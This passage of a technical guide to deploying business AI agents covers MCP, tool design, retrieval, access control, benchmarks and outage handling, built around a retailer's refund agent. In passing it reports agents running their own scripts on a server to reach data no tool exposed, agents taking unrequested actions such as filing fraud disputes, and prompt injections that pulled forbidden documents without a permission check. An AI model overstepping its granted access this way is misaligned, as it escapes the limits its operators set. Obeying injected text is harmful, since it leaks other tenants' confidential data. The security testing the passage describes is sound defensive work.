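The retailer can write its own four tools without a common standard. Once its agent also needs the parcel carrier's system and the accounting software, someone has to write a connection to each, and every other agent in the company may need the same connections. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard that lets agents share these connections. The owner of a system runs an MCP server that offers its tools, and the harness contains an MCP client. The client sends a `tools/list` request to get the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. Ten agents and ten systems then need 20 pieces of connecting software instead of up to 100.

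The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. According to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change is that the protocol no longer keeps sessions. Previously a client had to open a session, which tied it to one copy of the server unless all the copies shared a store of session data. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. A tool that has to keep data between calls can return an identifier, such as a basket number, for the model to pass back later. The model can see this identifier and use it with other tools, but could also copy it incorrectly.

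The Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the release candidate describe two other changes that would be useful for refunds. A server can answer a call with a question, such as whether to delete three files, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Schemas can also contain conditions, so the retailer could require a photo whenever the reason for a refund is "damaged".

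An MCP tool can carry a hint that repeating a call is safe. The default is that it isn't, so a client that follows the default will be cautious about retrying a refund. The Model Context Protocol (2026) article on these hints warns that clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. A hint also doesn't prevent a second payment, so the refund tool still needs its idempotency key.

A great many developers now use MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the MCP development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many businesses use MCP. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Anthropic donated the standard in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so a company that adopts it depends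 less on one vendor.

Pan and Hou point out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not make a tool any better. A vague description is just as vague when it arrives through MCP. How results reach the model is also an unsolved problem. According to the MCP roadmap of August 2026, a server can return the same output in several forms, and its developer cannot know which form the model will see. A developer may therefore put a warning in a part of the result that never reaches the model.

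### Hundreds of tools

Every tool on a connected server adds its schema to the model's input. Anthropic gives an example of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 at its launch in March 2026, so 55,000 tokens cost about 14 cents. The refund run sends the definitions in each of its five calls to the model, which brings the total to 69 cents. Caching lowers this to about 19 cents, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the price for input it has already processed.

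A long list of tools also makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy declines once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. The remedy is tool search, in which the model starts with a single tool that searches the catalogue, and the harness loads full definitions only for the few tools the search finds.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the initial input from 77,000 tokens to 8,700. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected and found a 47% reduction. That figure is smaller partly because it includes all the tokens used during the tasks. *Smart Tool Selection* (2025), from the makers of the Java framework Spring, reports reductions of 34% to 64% in preliminary tests with models from three vendors.

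Tool search has a less consistent effect on accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests, it raised the score of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the stronger Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI found no change for GPT-5.4. The tests differ, but they suggest that stronger models handle long tool lists better and that tool search now mainly saves money. With tool search, an agent may also fail to find the refund tool and tell the customer that refunds are impossible. Anthropic advises developers to give tools descriptive names and to keep the three to five most-used ones loaded. The retailer has only four tools, so it can keep them all loaded.

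### Descriptions and interfaces for agents

Most business APIs were written for programmers, who can ask a colleague when the documentation is unclear. In *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs as Tools*, Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues at IBM (2026) had a language model write better descriptions of each tool, then of each parameter, and finally add example values. They tested the results with three open models on 42 operations from the sales software Salesloft and 86 from Kubernetes, a system for managing servers.

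Better descriptions made little difference to which tool the models chose. On Salesloft, the models already chose correctly almost every time. On Kubernetes, a Llama model with 70 billion weights improved by 2.9 percentage points, or fewer than five of the 164 requests, and the smallest model did about 5% better with the original descriptions. Better descriptions helped more with the arguments. Parameter descriptions and examples substantially reduced the 70-billion-weight model's type errors, such as text in place of a number. However, the largest model, with 405 billion weights, often treated every parameter as text regardless of the description.

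More text can also distract a model. Bechard and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 access to the official product documentation. Its success rate rose from 68% to 72% on ERPNext, an open-source system for running a business, but fell from 74% to 67% on ServiceNow. ERPNext's pages explain the fields of each type of record, while ServiceNow's mostly explain which buttons to click. On both platforms, the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well with and without the documentation.

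Pan and Hou propose redesigning the tools themselves. An ordinary refund API requires an exact order number, but a customer may write only "the coffee machine I ordered last week". In their design, a tool can support up to six steps.

| Step | What the tool would do for this customer |
|---|---|
| Search | Find orders that match the description and give each a score from 0 to 1 |
| Disambiguate | Accept a clear match, or return the candidates so that the agent can ask |
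| Preview | Show that $89 would go back to the card, without changing anything |
| Execute | Pay the refund, with an idempotency key |
| Verify | Read the payment record again and compare it with the request |
| Recover | After a failure, return the cause, the alternatives and a suggested next step |

A tool that only reads data usually needs just the first step or two. The preview and verification steps address the failures described above. A preview can reveal an 89-cent refund before it happens, and verification can reveal a missing refund before the agent reports success. Both steps add calls, so the customer waits longer.

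Under Pan and Hou's disambiguation rule, the tool accepts the best match if its score is above a set threshold. If a customer bought two coffee machines, both orders could score above the threshold, and the tool would choose the higher-scoring one without asking. Before using the rule for refunds, a retailer should also require a clear gap between the top two scores.

Pan and Hou run 85 such tools in a business software product. Each tool returns a confidence score, and tools scoring above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 48% for those below 0.6. But 70% of the score is the tool's success rate over its last 100 calls, so a correlation would be expected. The comparison with human judgments covered only 20 tasks.

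### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures

The best-known public test of tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It gives a model a set of functions and a request, and checks whether the model calls the right functions with the right arguments. LLM Reference's *BFCL* gives the weights for version 4, which dates from July 2025:

overall score = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance.

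The agentic part covers web search and memory. The multi-turn part uses conversations where later calls depend on earlier ones. "Live" tasks use functions that users contributed, while "non-live" tasks use functions that the researchers prepared. The irrelevance part tests whether a model recognises that no available function suits the request.

In late October 2026, the 56 model variants that LLM Reference tracks had overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5. A model could reach 77.5 with 95% on each of the last three parts and only 70% on the agentic and multi-turn parts, so a model with a good overall score can still fail often in longer tasks. The top score dates from April, and LLM Reference does not record who ran the test or with what harness, so the score gives little information about the strongest models of the autumn. The retailer should look at the multi-turn and irrelevance scores, because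 its agent has conversations and must recognise requests that it can't fulfil. Web search matters much less.

Models also failed many tasks in tests with more realistic tools. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 67.2% on MCP Atlas, which uses many MCP servers, and 54.6% on Toolathlon, where one task is to collect assignments from emails, grade them and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

### Purpose-built tools, a terminal or a screen

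BFCL supplies the functions, but a business has to choose what its agent can use. Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, compared three options on 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab (a platform for software development) and 207 on ERPNext. The first agent used ready-made MCP servers, with 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and seven for ERPNext. The second operated each platform through a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. The third used a terminal to type commands and write short programs that called the platform's API. Software checked whether each task had produced the required result. For two of the models, the researchers added a fourth agent with one general tool that could send any request to the API.

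| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal | One general API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not tested |

The percentages are task success rates over all 729 tasks, and the dollar figures are the average model cost per task.

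The agents with MCP tools did badly largely because they lacked tools that many tasks required. The ServiceNow server had no tool for ordering from the catalogue, for example, and such gaps made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. On the 444 tasks that all three agents could in principle do, the agents with MCP tools succeeded 52% to 60% of the time, and those with a terminal 73% to 79%. Much of the remaining gap came from tools that let the agent fill in only a few of the fields that the API accepts.

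The general API tool is also a single structured tool with a schema, yet it did as well as the terminal and cost much less. The study is therefore strong evidence against narrow, incomplete sets of tools but weaker evidence for terminals. Bechard and colleagues accept that flexible API access explains most of the difference. They still recommend a terminal as the default because it lets an agent filter large results outside its context window and update dozens of records with one short program. This is reasonable, but their tasks rarely required either, and most needed only a handful of API calls on one platform.

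For three of the four models, agents using a browser were about as accurate as agents using a terminal, but cost two to six times as much. The extra cost is worth paying when the API can't do the job. On the ten tasks that required switching to another user's account, browser agents succeeded 95% of the time and terminal agents never did. With both a browser and a terminal, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.0%, no better than with either alone, because it used the browser too often. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4% with both, at $2.22 per task.

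A terminal gives an agent more ways to cause damage, and the study did not test this thoroughly. Its checks confirmed that the requested change was present, but not that everything else was unchanged, although a separate audit found that unintended changes were rare. None of the tasks involved an attacker. Narrow tools can also be unsafe. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with MCP tools created and ran a script on the server to reach data that no tool exposed. The permissions on the agent's login therefore matter as much as its list of tools.

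The retailer should build a dedicated tool for refunds because they are frequent and move money, and a fixed function can check the amount and attach the right idempotency key every time. An agent with a general API tool would have to get both right on each call. Broader access makes more sense for reading data, such as when an agent investigates why a parcel is late and nobody can predict which records it will need. The agent should use a browser only for systems that have no usable API, such as a small carrier's website.

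## Finding and using company documents

Before the refund agent cancels order 4817, it uses retrieval to find the rule that lets the customer cancel. If it finds the wrong rule, careful tool design won't help, because the payment system will usually process a refund even when the rules forbid it. Other business agents use retrieval to find manuals, contracts and procedures.

### From a document to the model's input

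Software first splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because a whole handbook would fill much of the context window and make the relevant lines harder for the model to find. But splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions. If one passage ends with "customers may cancel any order before it ships" and the next begins with "except personalised items", a search may return only the first. Developers reduce this risk by splitting at headings, letting neighbouring passages overlap and attaching the document's title to each passage.

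The software then builds an index, which makes the passages quick to search. A word index lists the passages that contain each word. The most common way to score them is a formula called BM25, which adds up the following over every word t in the query:

IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, A is the average length, and k and b are settings, typically about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of N passages contain the word, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)). If 20 of 1,000 passages contain "cancel" and 600 contain "order", the weights are 3.9 and 0.5, so a match on "cancel" counts nearly eight times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so in a passage of average length, three occurrences count only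 1.6 times as much as one.

A word index misses paraphrases. "I want my money back" has no useful word in common with a rule about "reimbursement for unshipped orders". An embedding index can match them. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that a neural network computes from a text. The network's training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The software computes an embedding a for the query and compares it with each passage's embedding b:

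similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the query is (0.8, 0.6), the reimbursement rule is (0.6, 0.8) and a guide to descaling coffee machines is (−0.6, 0.8). The rule's similarity to the query is 0.96 and the guide's is 0. Embeddings are less reliable for part numbers, where one different digit means a different product, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results.

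The software ranks the passages by score and keeps the best few, perhaps ten. If it keeps ten and the rule the customer needs ranks eleventh, that rule never reaches the model. Some systems add a reranker, a model that reads the query alongside each of the kept passages and scores them again. The harness then puts the remaining passages into the model's input, preferably with their titles and dates so that the model can cite them.

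### One search or several

In the simplest design, the harness searches once, using the customer's message as the query, and the model answers from the results. This takes little compute and works well for questions such as how long a card refund takes.

A customer's first message often lacks the fact that determines which company rule applies. For example, a customer asks to cancel an order, but the order lookup shows that the parcel left yesterday, so the agent needs the rule on returns. The customer then mentions that the last machine they bought leaked, so the rule on damaged goods may also apply. An agent with a search tool can write a new query at each of these points and follow references from one document to another. However, each search adds a delay, and the agent has to recognise when it needs to search.

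### Access rights

A search engine ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, examine this problem in systems where several tenants, such as departments or client companies, share one document store. They define secure retrieval as returning a document d to a user u only if

relevance(query, d) > threshold and permission(u, d) = permit.

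The system has to apply the second condition before the passages reach the model. The model may repeat any confidential passage in its input, and an instruction to keep it secret only makes that less likely. Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that the model may leak anything it receives.

The test store held 300 artificial documents, 100 each for the finance, engineering and legal departments. In 300 searches, a user from one department looked for another department's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage, while none did with the check. A further test used 90 prompt injections, which are texts written to override a model's instructions. Between 62% and 80% of them obtained forbidden passages without the check. None did with it, because the check depends on the user's identity, not the wording of the request.

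The high leak rates come from searches designed to find forbidden documents, so they don't predict how often ordinary questions would expose them. The leak rates of zero depend on the system identifying each user correctly and on every document being labelled with the right owner. If someone labels the payroll file "all staff", the check will let all staff read it.

The check added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took three to seven seconds to reply. When the check runs matters more than how long it takes. Some databases can apply permissions only after the search, by removing forbidden passages from the results. This is equally secure, but other tenants' passages may have filled all the top results before they are removed. In Arceo and Narsing's test of this method, the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000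 and 0.2% with 50,000. Databases that apply permissions during the search avoid this loss.

The check should also run on the company's server, because a tampered app on the user's device can skip a check that runs there. Running the agent's whole loop on the server added about three seconds per request in these tests. A company might accept that delay to protect confidential records, but would not need to for a public help page.

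When the retailer's agent searches on behalf of a customer, it should use that customer's access rights, even if the agent's own login can read everything. The system should recheck those rights as the conversation continues, because earlier results stay in the model's input. Some rules, such as the refund amount that triggers a fraud check, are harder to handle because the agent must apply them without revealing them. The retailer can put that amount in the refund tool's code so that the model never receives it.

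### Three errors and their measures

Even when the agent searches only permitted documents, it can get a rule wrong in three ways.

| Error | Example for order 4817 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right document | It returns the rule on returns after delivery, and the agent tells the customer to wait for the parcel | Document recall: needed documents that reached the model's input ÷ all needed documents |
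| The agent misapplies a document it has found | It deducts a fee that the rule reserves for shipped orders | Task success rate when testers supply exactly the right documents |
| The answer goes beyond the documents | It promises the money within 24 hours, which no document mentions | Unsupported statements ÷ all statements in the answer |

Measuring document recall requires someone to list the documents needed for each test task. A high average recall can still be inadequate. If a task needs 18 documents and the search has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all 18 only about 40% of the time.

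To measure unsupported statements, a person or an LLM judge compares each statement in the answer with the passages. A stricter test, which Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists among the firm's other tests, has 120 legal tasks and gives an agent no credit for a piece of work that contains one serious fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. This standard is sensible for refunds too, because one false promise can matter more than ten accurate sentences. A supported statement can still be false if the document behind it is out of date.

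### τ-Knowledge

The most detailed public test of these skills simulates a bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench, the test with simulated customers, by adding 698 linked documents, about 195,000 tokens, on accounts, cards, fees and the bank's internal procedures. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released *τ-Knowledge* in March 2026. On average, its 97 tasks require information from 18.6 documents and take 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33 calls.

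The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51, including those that open and close accounts, appear only in the documents, and the agent has to find a tool's exact name before using it. A failed search can therefore stop the agent from acting, as well as lead it to a wrong answer.

The simulated customer follows set rules at the important moments. In one task, the customer reports lost cards and, once the agent has frozen them, says one was in a jacket pocket. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to work out that the limit request must come first. A run succeeds only if the bank's database ends in the correct state. Human annotators checked 194 conversations and found serious mistakes by the simulated customer in only four.

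The researchers compared BM25, two embedding indexes and a terminal in which the agent could search the documents as files. Agents could search as often as they liked, and each BM25 or embedding search returned ten documents. In another condition, the researchers gave the model exactly the documents it needed in its input. The table shows the share of successful runs, with the models set to high reasoning effort except where noted.

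| Model | BM25 | OpenAI embeddings | Qwen embeddings | Terminal | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 23.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.5% | 8.2% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 17.8% | 18.3% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.8% | 17.5% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.2% |
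| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Average | 17.0% | 16.9% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 32.2% |

The best agent therefore succeeded in about a quarter of its runs. When a task counted as solved only if all four attempts succeeded (pass^4), the best score was 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks, by GPT-5.2 with Qwen embeddings. If all the tasks had been equally hard for that agent, its 24.7% success rate would have produced four successes in a row on only 0.4% of them. It evidently solved a small group of tasks reliably and most of the others rarely or never.

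Keyword search (BM25) and embeddings did equally well on average, probably because an agent that gets poor results can rephrase its query and try again. Agents made about 10 searches per task with embeddings and 11.4 with BM25. Adding a reranker did not significantly change the success rate. Shi and colleagues expect the choice of method to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

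The terminal had a small but statistically significant advantage, mostly for the models with high reasoning effort. The typical turn took 6.6 seconds longer with the terminal than with embeddings. The choice of model affected speed more. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus had almost the same success rate, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long.

Shi and colleagues also tried giving the model all 698 documents at once instead of having it search. The best success rate was about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching. Evidently, a context window large enough for the whole store did not remove the need to select the relevant documents. However, a small retailer with a rulebook of a few pages could reasonably put all of it into the input.

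### Failures of search and failures of reasoning

Most of the failures would probably have happened even with perfect search. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 75% of its runs with the terminal and 60% when the researchers supplied the right documents. GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 74% to 67%. Supplying the right documents also removed irrelevant ones that could distract the models, which may explain part of the improvement.

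Search was poor too. With OpenAI's embeddings, Opus retrieved an average of only 57% of the documents it needed during a run. GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28% from the same index, so the quality of the model's queries matters a great deal. Many runs must have had both problems. Perfect search would have raised Opus's success rate with that index from 18% to 40%, so most runs would still have failed.

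Shi and colleagues also had language models explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. In about 23% of failures, agents searched inefficiently or made unfounded assumptions. For example, when a customer asked for the best referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards, although other accounts also had bonuses. Another 14.5% involved products whose terms affect one another. In 5%, agents took actions in the wrong order, and in 4% they believed a customer without checking the bank's records. These four groups cover less than half of the failures, and the largest combines search errors with reasoning errors, so the comparison with supplied documents is better evidence.

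That comparison is worth running before a business pays for a better search engine. If the agent fails just as often when it is given the right documents, the money is better spent on clearer rules, a stronger model or checks in the tools.

### Scores since the launch

Scores have risen considerably. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge* update, which ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) dates to May, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% and solved 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts. Sierra describes the second figure as more than double the 9.3% at launch, but Shi and colleagues' best result was 13.4%, so the improvement over the best earlier agent was about 54%. The set-up had also changed, and each model could now use BM25, embeddings and a terminal together.

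The highest scores published since come from Artificial Analysis, which ran the test itself. It lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one of the test's 97 tasks, so their order means little. They are also not directly comparable with Sierra's figures, because the two organisations ran the models separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now classes the test as a legacy evaluation, so the ranking may omit the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, the highest known success rate has doubled since March, though about half the runs still fail.

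According to Sierra, the strongest agents keep searching as the conversation changes, while the weakest search once at the start and rely on what they found. For example, when a customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the procedure for escalating the complaint. It also searched more precisely, making 9.1 searches per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Many weaker agents took the right actions but then added unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

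Preparing the documents better may also help. Pinecone (2026), which sells search software, announced in August that agents using its new product had outperformed frontier models alone on τ-Knowledge. Pinecone has an interest in that result, so a business should repeat the comparison on its own documents.

The retailer's agent will probably fail less than half the time. Sierra reports that leading models often score above 80% on the older airline, retail and telecom tests, which don't require the agent to find its rules and tools in hundreds of documents. The retailer's agent has four tools and a short set of rules, so its job is closer to those tests than to the simulated bank.

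### Outdated and contradictory documents

The simulated bank's documents agree with one another by design. Shi and colleagues first stored each fee, limit and condition in a structured database, then had language models write the documents from it. Real companies rarely produce documents this way. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes company documents as constantly changing and spread across sources, but τ-Knowledge does not measure how agents handle conflicting documents.

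Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and leaves the old page in the document store. Both pages discuss returns in similar words, so both will rank highly, and the old one may come first. Without dates, the model has no sound basis for choosing between them. If only the old page reaches the model, the agent may follow it exactly and still give the wrong answer. Document recall won't reveal the mistake if the testers' list of needed documents is also out of date.

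The retailer can store each rule's start and end dates and have the search exclude rules that were not in force on the order's date, just as it excludes forbidden documents. The retailer should keep the old rules, because a customer who bought the machine before the change may still have 30 days. The software must also re-index a document whenever someone edits it, or searches will keep returning the old passages.

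Dates don't help when two current documents disagree, for example when the help page offers free returns and the warehouse manual charges for them. Someone at the company has to decide which document takes precedence. Until then, the agent should send the case to an employee and name both documents. The retailer could also copy the bank's design for its most important figures, keeping the return period in one database field and generating every page that mentions it from that field. Before release, the retailer should add an expired rule and a contradictory page to a test store and check what the agent does.

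### Guessing when no document has the answer

Sometimes the search finds nothing useful, and the agent has to admit it. Artificial Analysis measures a related tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 private factual questions that models answer from memory, without documents or tools. The firm calls the result a hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly.

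The denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the test that scoring that rewards correct answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question.

The rates differed widely between models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Cohere's Command A+. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, so earlier rates are not directly comparable.

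The 59% rate covers only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. The model answered more questions correctly than any other except Claude Fable 5.2. A model with a higher rate can give fewer wrong answers overall. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 18 wrong answers, while one that answers only 20 correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest gives 24.

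The rates also don't show how often a model misreads a rule in its input, or how often it invents one when told to use only the documents. They are still a reason for caution when a search fails, since a model that tends to guess from memory may fill the gap with a typical shop's return policy, which would sound plausible to the customer. Instructions may reduce this tendency considerably. Shi and colleagues told their agents not to make up policies. In the condition where the agents had no documents, they succeeded about 2% of the time, roughly what they would score by passing the two tasks that test for invented information and failing the other 95. However, two tasks are too few to settle the matter, and the models were older.

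The retailer can test this by removing the cancellation rule from a copy of its document store, asking the agent many times, in different words, to cancel order 4817, and counting how often the agent invents a rule or pays a refund without one. That count is a better guide to choosing a model for the shop than the model's AA-Omniscience rate.

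## Speed, outages and cost under load

An agent that has found the right rule for order 4817 still needs a model server to apply it. The refund run calls the model five times, and the server may also be handling requests from many other companies. The server's load affects how long the customer waits, whether the run finishes and sometimes what the agent writes.

### How one server handles many users

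For each call, a server first processes the whole input in parallel (prefill), then generates the reply token by token (decode). Agents tend to send long inputs and get short replies. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 recorded runs of agents working in a terminal. The median input was 25,600 tokens and the median reply was 160.

During prefill, the server computes numbers called keys and values for every input token. The model needs them again for each token it generates, so the server stores them in the processor's memory, in the key-value cache. This saves a lot of computing but takes up a lot of space. According to *Vesta* (2026), a single request of 64,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes on a model called Hy3. An Nvidia H100 processor typically has 80 gigabytes, which must also hold model weights.

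To generate a token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, the server can fetch the weights once to generate the next token for 50 requests. Early servers waited for every reply in a batch to finish before starting another batch, so places in the batch went unused after short replies finished. *SLIM* (2026) explains that current servers let requests join and leave the batch between tokens, and that the memory needed for key-value caches limits how many can run together.

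Requests that don't fit wait in a queue. The server can favour replies already in progress to keep their text flowing, but *Mind the Delay* (2026) points out that new requests then wait longer. Vendors also impose rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens each customer may send per minute, and reject calls above the cap. A retailer can therefore get errors on a busy morning even when the vendor has spare capacity.

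### Delay and failure over a whole task

Time to first token is the time between the server receiving a request and generating the first token of its reply. It matters most in a chat window, where the customer sees the text appear. Total response time matters more for tool calls, because the harness usually can't run a call until it is complete.

Averages can obscure the slowest responses, so engineers also report the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. *VIVID* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed 186 requests to a tourism company's agent during development. The median was 4.8 seconds and the 99th percentile was 26.8 seconds. With only 186 requests, the 99th percentile depends on the slowest two or three, so a business should time thousands of requests before relying on this measure.

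Delay can come mainly from parts of an agent other than the model. *Agent Memory* (2026) compared systems that store and look up an agent's past interactions. On identical hardware, the wait for the first token varied about a hundredfold, mainly because some systems used many more retrieval steps than others.

Suppose a complaint about a damaged coffee machine takes twelve model calls in sequence. If each call succeeds 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve succeed is

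0.995¹² ≈ 94.2%.

The chance that at least one of the twelve takes longer than the 99th-percentile latency is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%.

A delay that affects one call in a hundred therefore affects about one such task in nine.

The third calculation uses Little's law, which gives the average number of tasks in progress as the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration. If five tasks arrive every second and each lasts 60 seconds, then

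5 × 60 = 300 tasks are in progress.

If the server slows down and each task takes 120 seconds, the number of open tasks rises to 600, even though customers are writing in at the same rate. The retailer has to plan for this, since every open task takes up connections and memory.

The first two calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures come in clusters. If the missing 0.5% consisted entirely of outages lasting hours, nearly every one-minute task would fall entirely inside or outside an outage, and about 99.5% of tasks would finish. Fewer customers would have a problem, but nobody could get a refund during an outage.

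### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's API was available less than 99.5% of the time for much of 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for enterprises. Anthropic (2026) later reported improved figures of 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June and, by 26 August, 99.46%, or about 12 hours of disruption. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026. That figure combines all models, customer tiers and types of error, so a company that relies on one model may have seen lower availability.

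Incident records make the two vendors look more alike. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026, lists 303 disruptions of between one hour and a day for developers using Anthropic, totalling 838 hours, and 175 for those using OpenAI, totalling 887 hours. Each total is more than 5% of the period, which is hard to reconcile with the published uptime unless many of the disruptions affected only some models or some requests. For October 2026 alone, APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report October 2026* (2026) counted 11 incidents at Anthropic and six at OpenAI that the vendors themselves rated major or critical. A retailer should log the failures of its own calls, because none of these figures describes its mix of models and hours.

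Individual incidents often last longer than a customer will wait. On 3 October 2025, Anthropic's chat service, developer console and API all had problems, and about two hours and twenty minutes passed between the first notice and the message that everything was working again (*Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, 2025). On 24 August 2026, requests to several Claude models returned more errors than usual for almost three hours. After another broad outage on 13 November, Anthropic warned that scheduled tasks could start more than two hours late and that some had not run at all. Late and missed runs matter to companies whose agents work in overnight batches.

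The tools an agent relies on can also fail. For about 25 hours on 12 and 13 November, a fault at Microsoft caused many requests to fail in the mail, calendar and search tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365. During those hours, an agent could be unable to read an employee's email even when the model was working.

### Retries

The simplest response to a failed call is to retry it, which works well when failures are independent, for example when a connection drops. If each attempt fails 0.5% of the time, two attempts both fail 0.0025% of the time, and the twelve-call task finishes 99.97% of the time instead of 94.2%. A retried refund needs the same idempotency key as the first attempt, or the customer may get the money twice.

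During a shared outage, a retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt. Having a harness retry for thirty seconds doesn't help if the fault lasts three hours.

Retries can make an overload worse. If the harness retries each failed call up to three times, the server may receive four times its normal load. Retries at different levels of the software also multiply. If the harness makes up to four attempts and the vendor's client library makes up to four for each of those, a single request can reach the server 16 times.

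Developers limit this with backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. The harness might wait a random time of up to one second after the first failure, then up to two, four and eight seconds. The randomness prevents thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment. The harness should also stop after a few attempts and should not resend a call that the server rejected as malformed, since it will fail again.

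### Overloads that outlast their cause

An overload can persist long after demand returns to normal. Lu and colleagues ran a model on two H100 processors, one for prefill and one for decode. Agents started 3.3 sessions a minute, which used only about a twelfth of the prefill capacity, and the median time to first token was about 0.2 seconds. The researchers then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. After it returned to normal, the median time to first token rose to about 60 seconds, and useful throughput over the next hour fell from 138 sessions to 17.

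The cause was the key-value cache. Each input an agent sends mostly repeats the previous one (98% of the tokens in these sessions), so the server normally keeps the cache between calls and processes only the new part, which can reduce prefill work by a factor of up to 50. During the surge, the cache could not hold all the open sessions, and the server discarded the data of sessions waiting for a tool. When those sessions returned, it had to process their whole input again. This slowed every session, so sessions stayed open longer and more of them accumulated. The share of input tokens found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%.

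Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with a burst of short sessions. When they stopped all of the sessions at the end of the burst, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the sessions finish on their own, service stayed degraded for at least another hour.

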